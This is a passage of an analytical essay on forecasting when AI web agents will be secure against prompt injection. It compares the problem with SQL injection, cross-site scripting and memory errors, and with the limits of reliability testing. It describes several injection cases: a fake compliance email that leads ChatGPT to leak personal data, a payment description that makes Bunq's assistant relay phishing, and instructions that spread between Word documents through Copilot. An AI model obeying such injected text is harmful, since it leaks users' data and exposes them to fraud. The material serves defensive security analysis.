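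Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of inputs scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The forecast for the most dangerous of n inputs is made by setting the share to 1/n, solving for ψ and converting ψ back to a probability. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as record floods.

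Suppose 1 injection in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of hijacking an agent, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If a tester ran 1,000 such injections once each, almost certainly none would succeed. Yet extending the line through these two points predicts that the best of 10,000 injections would succeed 0.6% of the time, the best of 100,000 about 2% and the best of a million about 5%.

The method did fairly well on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a similar test, 72% of forecasts across all the sample sizes they tried were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. That accuracy is useful for spotting a serious problem but poor for deciding whether an agent meets a limit of 0.01%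 or 0.05%.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many inputs as they had tested. They assumed that inputs in real use would come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that attackers would not adapt. For web agents, the assumption about attackers is the more doubtful. The method would also be harder to apply to them. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular text directly from the model, but a hijack may involve a dozen actions on several pages, so a tester would have to run the whole task many times to estimate how likely the hijack is.

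### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers reached the limits of testing long before web agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information about it, the probability that it survives a further time t is

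t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours must therefore first see it run for that long, which is about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to counts of attacks. An agent that has resisted 30,000 independent attacks without a hijack has a 50% chance of resisting all of the next 30,000. If 1 task in 1,000 were attacked, a provider whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would face 30,000 attacks in three days.

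A developer's good record is one reason an observer might start with more confidence, but it supports only a limited amount. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten secure models in a row, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is not secure. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix is weaker evidence afterwards. AI developers replace whole models every few months, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worse in the browser test than its predecessor.

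In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers have made large tests easier to run, but noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test correctly recognises failures. If an AI judge never notices one kind of data leak, a test will record zero leaks of that kind even after three million trials. Littlewood and Strigini also objected when readers took their argument as setting a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

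An intelligent attacker makes the problem harder because these calculations are valid only if the test cases represent real use. Suppose 1 in 100,000 possible injections hijacks an agent every time. A tester who tries 30,000 at random has a 74% chance of finding none of them. An attacker who does find one can put it on every page the agent visits, raising the success rate per encounter from 0.001% to 100%. Because the risk depends on how hard successful attacks are to find, measuring how common they are through random testing is not enough to estimate it.

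That difficulty can change quickly, as it did when Gray Swan retrained its automated attacker. A rule-of-three bound calculated before the retraining would have applied only to the old attacker.

### Reducing what a test has to show

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that its complex software does not need to be extremely reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant had to be safer than that, engineers had to add separate protection.

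For payment agents, the equivalent is to limit the loss, for example with the $200 cap on payments that nobody has separately approved. If attackers target 1 task in 10, cutting the maximum loss from $5,000 to $200 raises the acceptable attack success rate from 0.01% to 0.25% and reduces the number of clean trials needed from 30,000 to 1,200. With the same cap, if attackers target only 1 task in 1,000, the acceptable rate is 25%, and about a dozen clean trials would be enough.

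A second layer of protection can also help, but less than multiplying the two layers' failure rates would suggest. If the model fails against 1% of attacks, a filter misses 1%, and the failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the assumption of independence for software because some inputs are hard for every version of a program. A correlation of just 0.1 between the two failures raises the combined rate to 0.11%, about 11 times the rate for independent failures.

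The calculation is safer when the second layer is simple enough that it may have no flaws at all. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby studied such designs, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes as needing only simple arithmetic to assess:

probability of failure ≤ probability that the complex part fails × probability that the simple part is flawed

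Suppose 300 trials without a hijack support a hijack rate of at most 1%, and engineers are 99% confident that a short program enforcing the payment limit has no flaw. Multiplying the 1% hijack rate by the 1% chance of a flaw gives at most a 0.01% chance that an attack hijacks the agent and the program is flawed. We can multiply them because whether the program has a flaw does not vary from one attack to the next.

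The 99% must come from inspecting the program or proving mathematically that it works, since testing it would run into the same limits. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain errors and that the system a proof describes may not match the real one. A guarantee also covers only what the engineers specified. A program that blocks payments above $200 doesn't stop an agent from pasting a patient's diagnosis into a web form. A clinic would need a separate rule for that, or far more evidence from tests.

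## How long SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors took to decline

Testing alone cannot show when web agents will be safe enough, so a forecaster also needs to know how long the software industry took to control older flaws. Those flaws can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors have the longest records.

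For each flaw, a forecaster needs the dates of its first public description, the discovery of a root fix (one that removes the cause instead of blocking particular attacks), the adoption of that fix as a default in common tools, and the first measured decline, along with the flaw's position in 2025 and 2026. The decline is the hardest to date because the number of reports, their share of all reports, and the harm the flaw causes often move in different directions.

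### SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a hotel's staff look up guests by surname, and the website builds each query by pasting in whatever they type:

`SELECT room FROM guests WHERE name = 'Silva'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If the guest is called O'Brien, the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name, can't interpret the remaining letters and returns an error. The error is harmless, but it occurs because the database treats part of the name as part of a command. Someone who typed a working command after the apostrophe might get the database to run it.

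The first public description of SQL injection appeared on 25 December 1998 in the online hacker magazine Phrack. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by rain.forest.puppy (1998), used the example of a phone directory that visitors search by number. If a visitor typed a number followed by a second query, Microsoft's database ran both. According to the article, Microsoft replied that this was not a problem when told of it. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies rain.forest.puppy as Jeff Forristal.

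One kind of Microsoft web file already doubled every apostrophe a visitor typed, which tells the database to treat the apostrophe as part of the text. This protected queries containing names but not phone numbers, because numbers aren't enclosed in quotation marks, so an attacker could alter the query without typing an apostrophe. Forristal suggested several checks of this sort but thought it best to store the queries in the database and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters.

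In a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a placeholder for the name (`WHERE name = ?`) and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the name, so neither a name like O'Brien nor an attacker's input can change the command. This root fix was public on the same day as the flaw. MySQL, a free database that many small websites used, added support for parameterised queries in 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

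Programmers also began to use libraries that write the SQL for them. Hibernate, a library for Java, came out in 2001, and Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, in 2005. Both use parameters unless the programmer writes raw SQL. heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* credits such libraries, along with parameterised queries, for the later decline in SQL injection. But the libraries protected only the websites that used them, and many websites then ran on PHP code that pasted text straight into queries.

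Reports of SQL injection multiplied while the fix was spreading. The CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws run by the US nonprofit MITRE, had 6 reports in 2001 and 944 in 2006, according to MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*. In an informal 2006 test mentioned in Freitag's *Web Application Vulnerabilities trump Buffer Overflows*, 11.3% of 1,000 websites were vulnerable. Automated attacks reportedly compromised more than half a million websites in 2008, according to the Pwnie Awards, which are tongue-in-cheek security prizes.

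The yearly number of reports then fell by more than two-thirds between 2008, when it peaked at about 1,100, and 2012, according to CVE Details, a website that tallies the CVE list. By 2022 it had risen well above the 2008 peak. A forecaster in 2012 could therefore have concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the flaw was disappearing.

The rankings of OWASP, a nonprofit that lists the ten most serious risks to web applications every few years, look more encouraging. OWASP ranked injection, a category that includes SQL injection, sixth in 2004, second in 2007 and first in 2010. Injection was still first in 2013, according to eWeek's *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks* (2013), and in 2017. In 2021 it fell to third, even though OWASP had just added cross-site scripting to the category, according to the security company Invicti.

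OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks injection fifth, two places lower than in the previous edition. The drop is weak evidence of further progress, because two other categories overtook injection, which could have happened even if injection was as common as before. However, OWASP now describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

In 2023, 25 years after Forristal described SQL injection and how to fix it, a criminal group called Cl0p used the flaw to steal data through MOVEit, a product that companies use to transfer files. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security company Emsisoft in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

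CISA (2024) released the joint alert with the FBI on 25 March 2024. The agencies urged executives at software companies to order formal code reviews and eliminate the entire class of flaw, and noted that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. They also warned against relying on filters that clean up user input, because attackers can often get around them, as Forristal did with phone numbers.

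### Cross-site scripting

Web pages mix text with code, and browsers recognise the code by its angle brackets. Suppose a guest posts the review `Great <b>breakfast</b>` on a hotel's website, and the site copies it into the page unchanged. Other visitors will see "breakfast" in bold because their browsers follow the guest's formatting instruction. That is harmless, but if the review contained a script, the browsers would run it with the same access to visitors' accounts as the site's own scripts. The same-origin policy doesn't stop this, because the script arrives as part of the hotel's page.

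The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, published an advisory about the problem on 2 February 2000. It included the root fix, called escaping, in which a site replaces special characters in outside text with codes before putting the text into a page. The browser displays these codes as ordinary characters instead of treating them as HTML. Visitors would then see the review with its angle brackets intact and nothing in bold.

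This was hard because programmers had to remember to do it everywhere. MITRE explained in 2007 that every input to a web application could be an opening for cross-site scripting, so one oversight could leave the application vulnerable. Browsers made it harder by trying to repair badly written code, which could turn text that had passed a filter into a working script.

Web toolkits eventually began escaping text automatically, starting with Django 1.0 in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. A programmer who forgets about security then still gets a safe page, and the usual mistake is to display stray symbols, which someone soon notices. PHP has never escaped text automatically, and many recent reports of cross-site scripting concern plug-ins for WordPress, which is written in PHP. Automatic escaping can still fail if a programmer switches it off or puts text somewhere that needs a different encoding,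 such as inside a script.

Browser makers added a second barrier, Content Security Policy, from about 2011. A site sends the browser a list of approved sources for scripts, and the browser refuses to run any others. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google examined about 1.7 million hosts with such policies and found that 99.34% had a policy that gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Many had approved a large outside domain that also hosted a file an attacker could use to run scripts, as 14 of the 15 most commonly approved domains did. The number of sites using the defence was therefore a very poor measure of progress.

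Another defence, Trusted Types, deals with scripts that build parts of a page inside the browser, where the website's server can't escape the text. The browser then rejects ordinary text wherever it could run as code, unless an approved function has processed it first. Google added Trusted Types to Chrome in 2020, and Safari and Firefox added it at least five years later. Each site also has to switch it on, which can mean rewriting old scripts.

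Cross-site scripting was the most reported type of flaw in 2006, with 1,282 reports. It also ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks types of flaw by how often people report them and how severe they are on average. SQL injection is second, up from third the year before. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists no newer edition as of late October 2026.

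There is no good evidence that cross-site scripting has become less common across the industry. It fell in OWASP's rankings from first place in 2007 to third in 2013 and seventh in 2017, but OWASP stopped ranking mainly by frequency in 2010, and the lower rank reflected a judgement about severity. In 2017, OWASP still estimated that about two-thirds of applications had the flaw.

### Memory errors

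Suppose a booking program written in C, a programming language from the early 1970s, reserves eight bytes of memory for the destination, one per letter, and uses the next byte for the number of nights. If a guest types "Copenhagen", the ninth letter, "e", overwrites the number of nights. Computers store "e" as 101, so the booking is now for 101 nights.

This is a buffer overflow, the best-known kind of memory error. An attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can overwrite something more valuable, such as the address of the next instruction the program will run. Another common memory error, called use after free, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has given up, which may now hold something else.

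A study for the US Air Force described buffer overflows in 1972. The first famous attack to use one came on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The Morris worm, as it became known, spread partly by overflowing a buffer in a service that looked up information about users. It infected an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet.

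The root fix for memory errors existed before they were first described. Some programming systems of the 1960s checked every access to a list, which would have prevented a program from storing a ninth letter in a space meant for eight. Java, released in 1995, brought such checks to a huge number of ordinary programs. But developers kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and its successor C++, because the checks and automatic memory management made programs slower and gave developers less control.

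For these programs, developers instead tried to make errors harder to exploit. StackGuard, released in 1998, places a secret value next to the address that attackers want to overwrite. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the value, and the program stops when it detects the change. Address randomisation, which a Linux project called PaX introduced in 2001, loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who takes control of the program doesn't know which address to send it to. Microsoft included address randomisation in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007.

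Neither defence removes the errors. In 2019, Matt Miller of Microsoft reported that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed each year since 2006. The defences made attacks harder, but programmers were still making the same mistakes more than a decade later.

Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, was the first widely used language to combine C's low-level control with protection from most memory errors. It enforces its rules mainly during compilation, so the finished program does little extra work. Google began to support Rust in Android's system code in 2021.

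The best evidence of a decline comes from Android. Google (2024) reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, as its developers moved to safer languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time by November 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown.

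Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One case is too few for a precise rate, but the 95% upper bound is just under 1 per million lines, about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its errors. Even if they have found only a tenth of them, Rust would have about 500 times fewer per line than C and C++.

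That one error never reached a public release, and Android's memory system would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. Rust also saved work. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and they undid medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Reports, shares and harm

In 2006, buffer overflows made up 7.8% of the flaws on the CVE list, while memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed. These figures can both be right because Microsoft's products contain a great deal of C and C++, while the CVE list covers all kinds of software, including small web programs by beginners. Microsoft's category is also broader than buffer overflows. A forecaster who compared one figure with the other would mistake these differences for a change over time.

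The number of reports depends on how much code exists, how many flaws it contains per line, and how hard people look for them. Suppose the amount of code grows tenfold while flaws per line fall by 80%. If people find the same proportion of flaws as before, the number of reports doubles, even though programmers have become five times better at avoiding the flaw.

Far more software flaws are reported each year now than in the 2000s. Neuhaus and Zimmermann's *Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models* covers all 39,393 flaws on the CVE list up to the end of 2009. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a dataset of 39,080 flaws from the year to 1 June 2025 alone. In that dataset, reports of cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 from the previous year and reports of SQL injection by almost 1,000, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE attributes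 part of the increase to the general growth in reports and to gaps in the earlier data, so it doesn't show that web programmers became more careless.

The CVE list also leaves out many flaws, because it covers software that people distribute and not the custom code of a single website. A bank could fix a hundred SQL injection flaws in its own site without affecting the count.

Dividing by the total number of reports removes some of the effect of growth, but each flaw's share then depends on how many reports there are of other flaws. Between 2001 and 2006, reports of buffer overflows rose from 279 to 541, while their share fell from 19.5% to 7.8% because the total grew almost fivefold. Much of that growth came from reports of flaws in web applications, which MITRE said beginners could find by typing an apostrophe or a one-line script into a form. Among flaws that operating system makers announced,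 buffer overflows were still the most common in 2006, at 16.1%. They also ranked first in separate data from the telecoms company Telus, according to Dark Reading's *Buffer Overflows Are Top Threat, Report Says* (2007).

Android's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 223 memory errors were 76% of the total in 2019, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities that year. Google put the share for 2022 at 35%, which implies about 158 other vulnerabilities alongside the 85 memory errors. Had the number of other vulnerabilities stayed at 70, the share would have fallen only to 55%. Memory errors did decline, but more than a third of the fall in their share came from the increase in other vulnerabilities.

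Rankings can change because the counting method changes. For the 2025 list, MITRE stopped merging narrow types of flaw into broader ones. As a result, three kinds of buffer overflow that had not been eligible the year before entered the top 25, without any change in the software.

A risk threshold depends on harm, which is the hardest of the three to measure. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the types of flaw in 182 entries from that catalogue by frequency and severity. Cross-site scripting ranks tenth, although it is first among reported flaws. SQL injection is outside the top ten, and memory errors rank second, third and ninth.

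Cross-site scripting was the most reported flaw, but attackers are known to have used few of the reported cases. MITRE's figures show seven entries for it in the catalogue for that year. Reports of it rose by more than 3,000, so the total was at least that high, and fewer than 1 in 400 led to a known attack. However, MITRE warns that the catalogue may underrepresent attacks that are hard to detect.

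The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage they cause. SQL injection has only four entries for the year, but one SQL injection campaign in 2023 affected almost 95 million people. A type of flaw can become rare and still be dangerous if the remaining cases are in software that thousands of organisations use.

### Why new code improves before old code

A new tool can make new code safer with little effort, but making existing code safer requires someone to find each flaw or rewrite the program, and a rewrite can introduce new faults. After subtracting deletions, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android in 2025, but Android still contained the C++ from earlier years.

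That turns out to be less of a problem than it sounds, because old code that people maintain gets safer by itself. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, since people have had time to find and fix them. If the number falls at a steady proportional rate, it halves every

h = 5 / log₂(3.4) ≈ 2.8 years

or every 1.7 years with the higher figure. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden memory errors, and its developers add new ones as fast as they remove old ones. If they write all new code in a safe language from now on, about 230 errors will remain after six years at the slower rate. If only half of the new code is safe, about 610 will remain. No one has to rewrite the old program in either case.

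Android's memory errors fell by 62% between 2019 and 2022, faster than this calculation predicts from Rust alone. Google didn't support Rust in the system until 2021, and its developers were still adding much more C++ than Rust in 2022. Java and Kotlin, which also prevent most memory errors, accounted for part of the shift to memory-safe languages, and better testing probably helped. The Android figures are therefore good evidence that a large, well-funded project can reduce memory errors quickly, though it is hard to tell from them how much any one change contributed.

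The calculation also assumes that somebody keeps looking for flaws and that users install the fixes. Google can do both for much of Android. A small company that paid for a website in 2006 may have nobody to do either, and its SQL injection flaws can last as long as the website does. This is one reason that some flaws of a given type usually remain long after most have been fixed.

### Whether AI tools shortened the tail in 2026

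AI tools could shorten that tail by searching old code that nobody has time to read. DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for such tools in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and fixed 43 without human help.

It is much harder to tell whether such tools made a measurable difference in 2026. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) show an eightfold jump in patched vulnerabilities in a single month. AI could be the cause, but so could the release schedule. Google published no Android fixes in July 2025, for example, and more than 100 that September.

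A successful search for old flaws would also look bad at first. Suppose the developers of the earlier program with 1,000 hidden errors stopped adding new ones. At the slower rate, people would find about 220 errors in the first year and 80 in the fifth, leaving about 290 undiscovered after five years. If AI tools tripled the rate of discovery, people would find about 520 in the first year and 27 in the fifth, leaving about 24. A forecaster who saw reports more than double in the first year might conclude that the program was getting worse.

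Researchers could more easily tell the two explanations apart if developers published the age of each flaw they fixed. Many of the flaws should be years old if AI tools are clearing a backlog, while most should be recent if programmers are adding more. If there is a backlog, reports should also fall once the tools have searched the same code several times. Attackers can use the same tools, so harm might rise during the search, especially on devices whose owners install updates late, even if the flaws end up declining sooner.

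### The dates and lags compared

These three flaws are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they may make the usual delay look longer than it is. Format string errors, in which a C program treats a user's text as printing instructions, took less time to decline. They became widely known around 2000, and Neuhaus and Zimmermann described them as "in steep decline" by the end of 2009. Programmers could find the risky commands with a simple code search, and compilers began to warn about them.

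The time to decline also depends on the starting point. Memory errors in Android declined almost half a century after the Air Force study, but about five years after Rust's first stable version. Most of the delay came before there was a practical fix for system code. For the two web flaws, the fix was available from the start, but people were slow to use it.

| | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Memory errors |
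|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | 1998 | 2000 | 1972 |
| Root fix known | 1998 | 2000 | 1960s for most programs; 2015 for system code |
| Fix in common tools | About 2005, by default | 2008 to 2010, by default | 1995 for ordinary programs (Java); 2021 for Android's system code, as an option |
| First measured decline | 2021, in OWASP's ranking only | None across the industry | 2020, in Android |
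| Position in 2025 and 2026 | 2nd in MITRE's list; outside the top ten for exploited flaws | 1st in MITRE's list; 10th for exploited flaws | 5th, 7th and 8th in MITRE's list; 2nd, 3rd and 9th for exploited flaws; under 20% of Android's vulnerabilities |
| Lag from description to root fix | None | None | None for most programs; 43 years for system code |
| Lag from root fix to common tools | About 7 years | 8 to 10 years | About 30 years for ordinary programs; 6 years for Android's system code |
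| Lag from description to decline | 23 years | More than 25 years so far | 48 years |

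## Whether those histories apply to AI agents

Prompt injection resembles the three older flaws in one way, which is that an outsider supplies data and the software acts on it as an instruction. If they were alike in other ways too, a forecaster could get a date by adding the older flaws' lags to the year prompt injection was named. The best-known argument against doing so came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

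### Why prompt injection may never go away

David C begins with databases, which treat instructions as operations to perform and data as something to store or use in a query. Programmers can therefore make a database keep the two apart. The fixes that address the root cause of the older flaws all enforce this separation. Parameterised queries do so for SQL, and David C's equivalent for memory errors is Memory Tagging Extension, an ARM processor feature that labels memory by purpose.

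A language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and David C argues that filters, labels and training can only add that distinction on top. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He says organisations should plan for the remaining risk, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate it.

Research from 2026 supports what David C says about models. Software puts tags around each part of a model's input to show whether it came from the user, the system or the model's own reasoning. Willison describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tags to identify its source. When the researchers rewrote their attacks to sound less like the role they imitated, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although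 a human reader would barely notice the change.

Developers also can't copy the SQL fix directly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no grammar that would let a developer set the structure of a command in advance. A useful agent must follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a hotel booking page telling guests to enter their names as they appear on their passports.

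*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Gray Swan and several universities, notes that attackers could still supply false data even if agents perfectly separated instructions from data. For example, an invoice could show a thief's account number without containing any instruction to the agent.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a proof. Suppose a program sees only a model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If half of the cases are trusted, the lowest error rate any such program can reach is

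½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text look the same inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. Pant and colleagues found plenty of overlap at the level of single tokens. Depending on how the model splits up text, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system instructions also appeared in ordinary users' messages. They add that training covers a finite number of phrasings, whereas an attacker can rephrase a request endlessly, so training can't guarantee that the model will treat every version alike.

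A proof that security cannot be guaranteed is much weaker than a proof that attacks will often work. If the total variation distance (TV) were 0.999, the error would be only 0.05%, and the proof does not give a value of TV for text written by a skilled attacker. The two small models that Pant and colleagues attacked refused every harmful request. The proof does not apply to systems in which something outside the model authorises each action. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), call the problem unsolvable at one point but then admit that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible.

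### Whether scams are a better comparison

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company developed the comparison in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) because the most effective attacks increasingly resembled lies rather than commands. One email from 2025 was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in tests on ChatGPT.

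A filter could stop that email only by detecting that the compliance system was fake, which is as hard as detecting any other lie. OpenAI therefore recommends treating agents like customer service staff. Companies expect some customers to deceive staff, so they limit the refunds staff can give.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. In The Decoder's view, OpenAI is shifting responsibility to users, or at least suggesting that agents may fall for scams because people do. Willison has a different objection. He would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing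 that trust, but an AI system would not.

These are good reasons to hold developers responsible for losses, but they don't show that the losses will be larger. A more serious difference for forecasting is that agents built on the same model can fail together, while a scam that fools one person will fail on many others. Scams are still a better comparison than SQL injection in one respect, because a scammer can always invent a new story and no fixed rule can decide whether a message is honest.

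### Whether a permanent flaw rules out high-stakes use

The Decoder also argues that until someone solves the underlying flaw, it is hard to justify using agents for sensitive tasks such as banking. That doesn't follow, because a risk can be permanent and still be small. Suppose the attack success rate per encounter, r, falls towards a floor f that no developer can get below:

r(t) = f + (r₀ − f) × 2^(−t/h)

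Here r₀ is today's rate and h is the time it takes for the gap between the rate and the floor f to halve. If the rate starts at 2% and the gap halves every year, an agent with no floor would reach the payment agent's stricter limit of 0.01% in 7.6 years. A floor of 0.005% would delay this by only a year. With a floor of 0.02%, the agent would never meet that limit, but after about a year it would meet the 1% limit for agents that rarely encounter attacks. David C and OpenAI give reasons to think f is above zero, but nobody has a good estimate of how far above.

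Banks already depend on databases, web pages and programs written in C, even though nobody has eliminated the three older flaws from such software. All three rank in the top eight of MITRE's 2025 list. But a single bank can remove SQL injection from its own website by using parameterised queries everywhere, even if the flaw survives elsewhere in the industry. If David C is right, no bank can do the same for an agent, which will always have some chance of being fooled when it reads a stranger's text. Payment fraud is a closer parallel, since banks accept a small chance of loss on every transaction and use limits and refunds to keep total losses tolerable.

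People gave up some flawed technologies rather than tolerate them. Browser makers removed Adobe's Flash plug-in around the end of 2020, after years of attacks on it. A forecaster who looks only at technologies still in use will miss such cases.

Willison sets a better limit on deployment than The Decoder does. In June 2026, he wrote about a public challenge in which some 2,000 people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. Even if the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, five times the payment agent's stricter limit. Willison found the result encouraging but still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. His advice applies more clearly to private data than to refundable payments, because a leak can't be undone.

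Some banks have deployed AI assistants without waiting for a solution. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has one that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain that a stranger could send a customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could pass on a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents, so it had a reason to publicise the flaw. The case still shows that an institution may approve a use before it understands the risk, so forecasting when banks will adopt agents is a poor substitute for forecasting when agents will be secure enough.

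### What could make agents faster or slower to secure

Most of the delay in controlling SQL injection and cross-site scripting came after the fix existed, because programmers had to adopt it one website at a time. Web agents could avoid much of that delay because a few companies supply most of the models and can update them centrally. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections in 2025, the company trained a new version of its Atlas agent against them and sent it to all users. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas a website from 2006 may still run its original code.

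Automated testing gives developers another advantage that web programmers lacked in 1998. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed, and it has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders don't. Strong default defences matter because many customers add few of their own. In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, only 34.7% said their organisation had bought and deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection. The rest said it had not or couldn't confirm it.

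However, a central supplier doesn't always fix problems quickly. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy found hidden instructions that could spread from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published it, and still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

Progress could also be slower because attackers have AI too. OpenAI notes that its automated attacker improves as the underlying models do, and a criminal's would too. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of almost $893 million. Those scams targeted people, so they show that criminals have adopted AI but not that they are using it against agents.

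Meanwhile, users are giving agents more access. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) described customers who had given their bank passwords to agents the banks had never vetted. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Wider access increases the loss from a hijack, so the acceptable attack success rate falls, as it does when exposure rises.

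The hardest problem may be defining a safe action. On every website, a guest's surname should never act as a database command, but agents have no rule as simple. If a hotel's page asks for a deposit through a different payment site, the request could be routine or theft. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody has a formal specification of which actions an agent should take in which circumstances. Users describe their limits in phrases such as "do not share sensitive data", and what counts as sensitive depends on the task. Without a specification, engineers can't prove that a defence enforces the right policy.

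Central updates spread a fix faster, but they don't help anyone find one. The closest precedent among the older flaws is therefore probably memory errors in system code, where most of the delay came before a practical fix existed. A forecaster who adds only the 7 to 10 years that the web fixes took to reach common tools assumes that an equivalent fix for agents already exists.

### Phishing, spam, card fraud and altered images

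Phishing dates from the 1990s, yet in 2025 the FBI still received 191,561 complaints about it and the related practice of spoofing, more than about any other type of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Business email compromise, in which a thief poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a supplier, to redirect a payment, cost victims $3 billion that year, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Companies have kept using email for invoices despite this risk, and a payment agent would face much the same trick.

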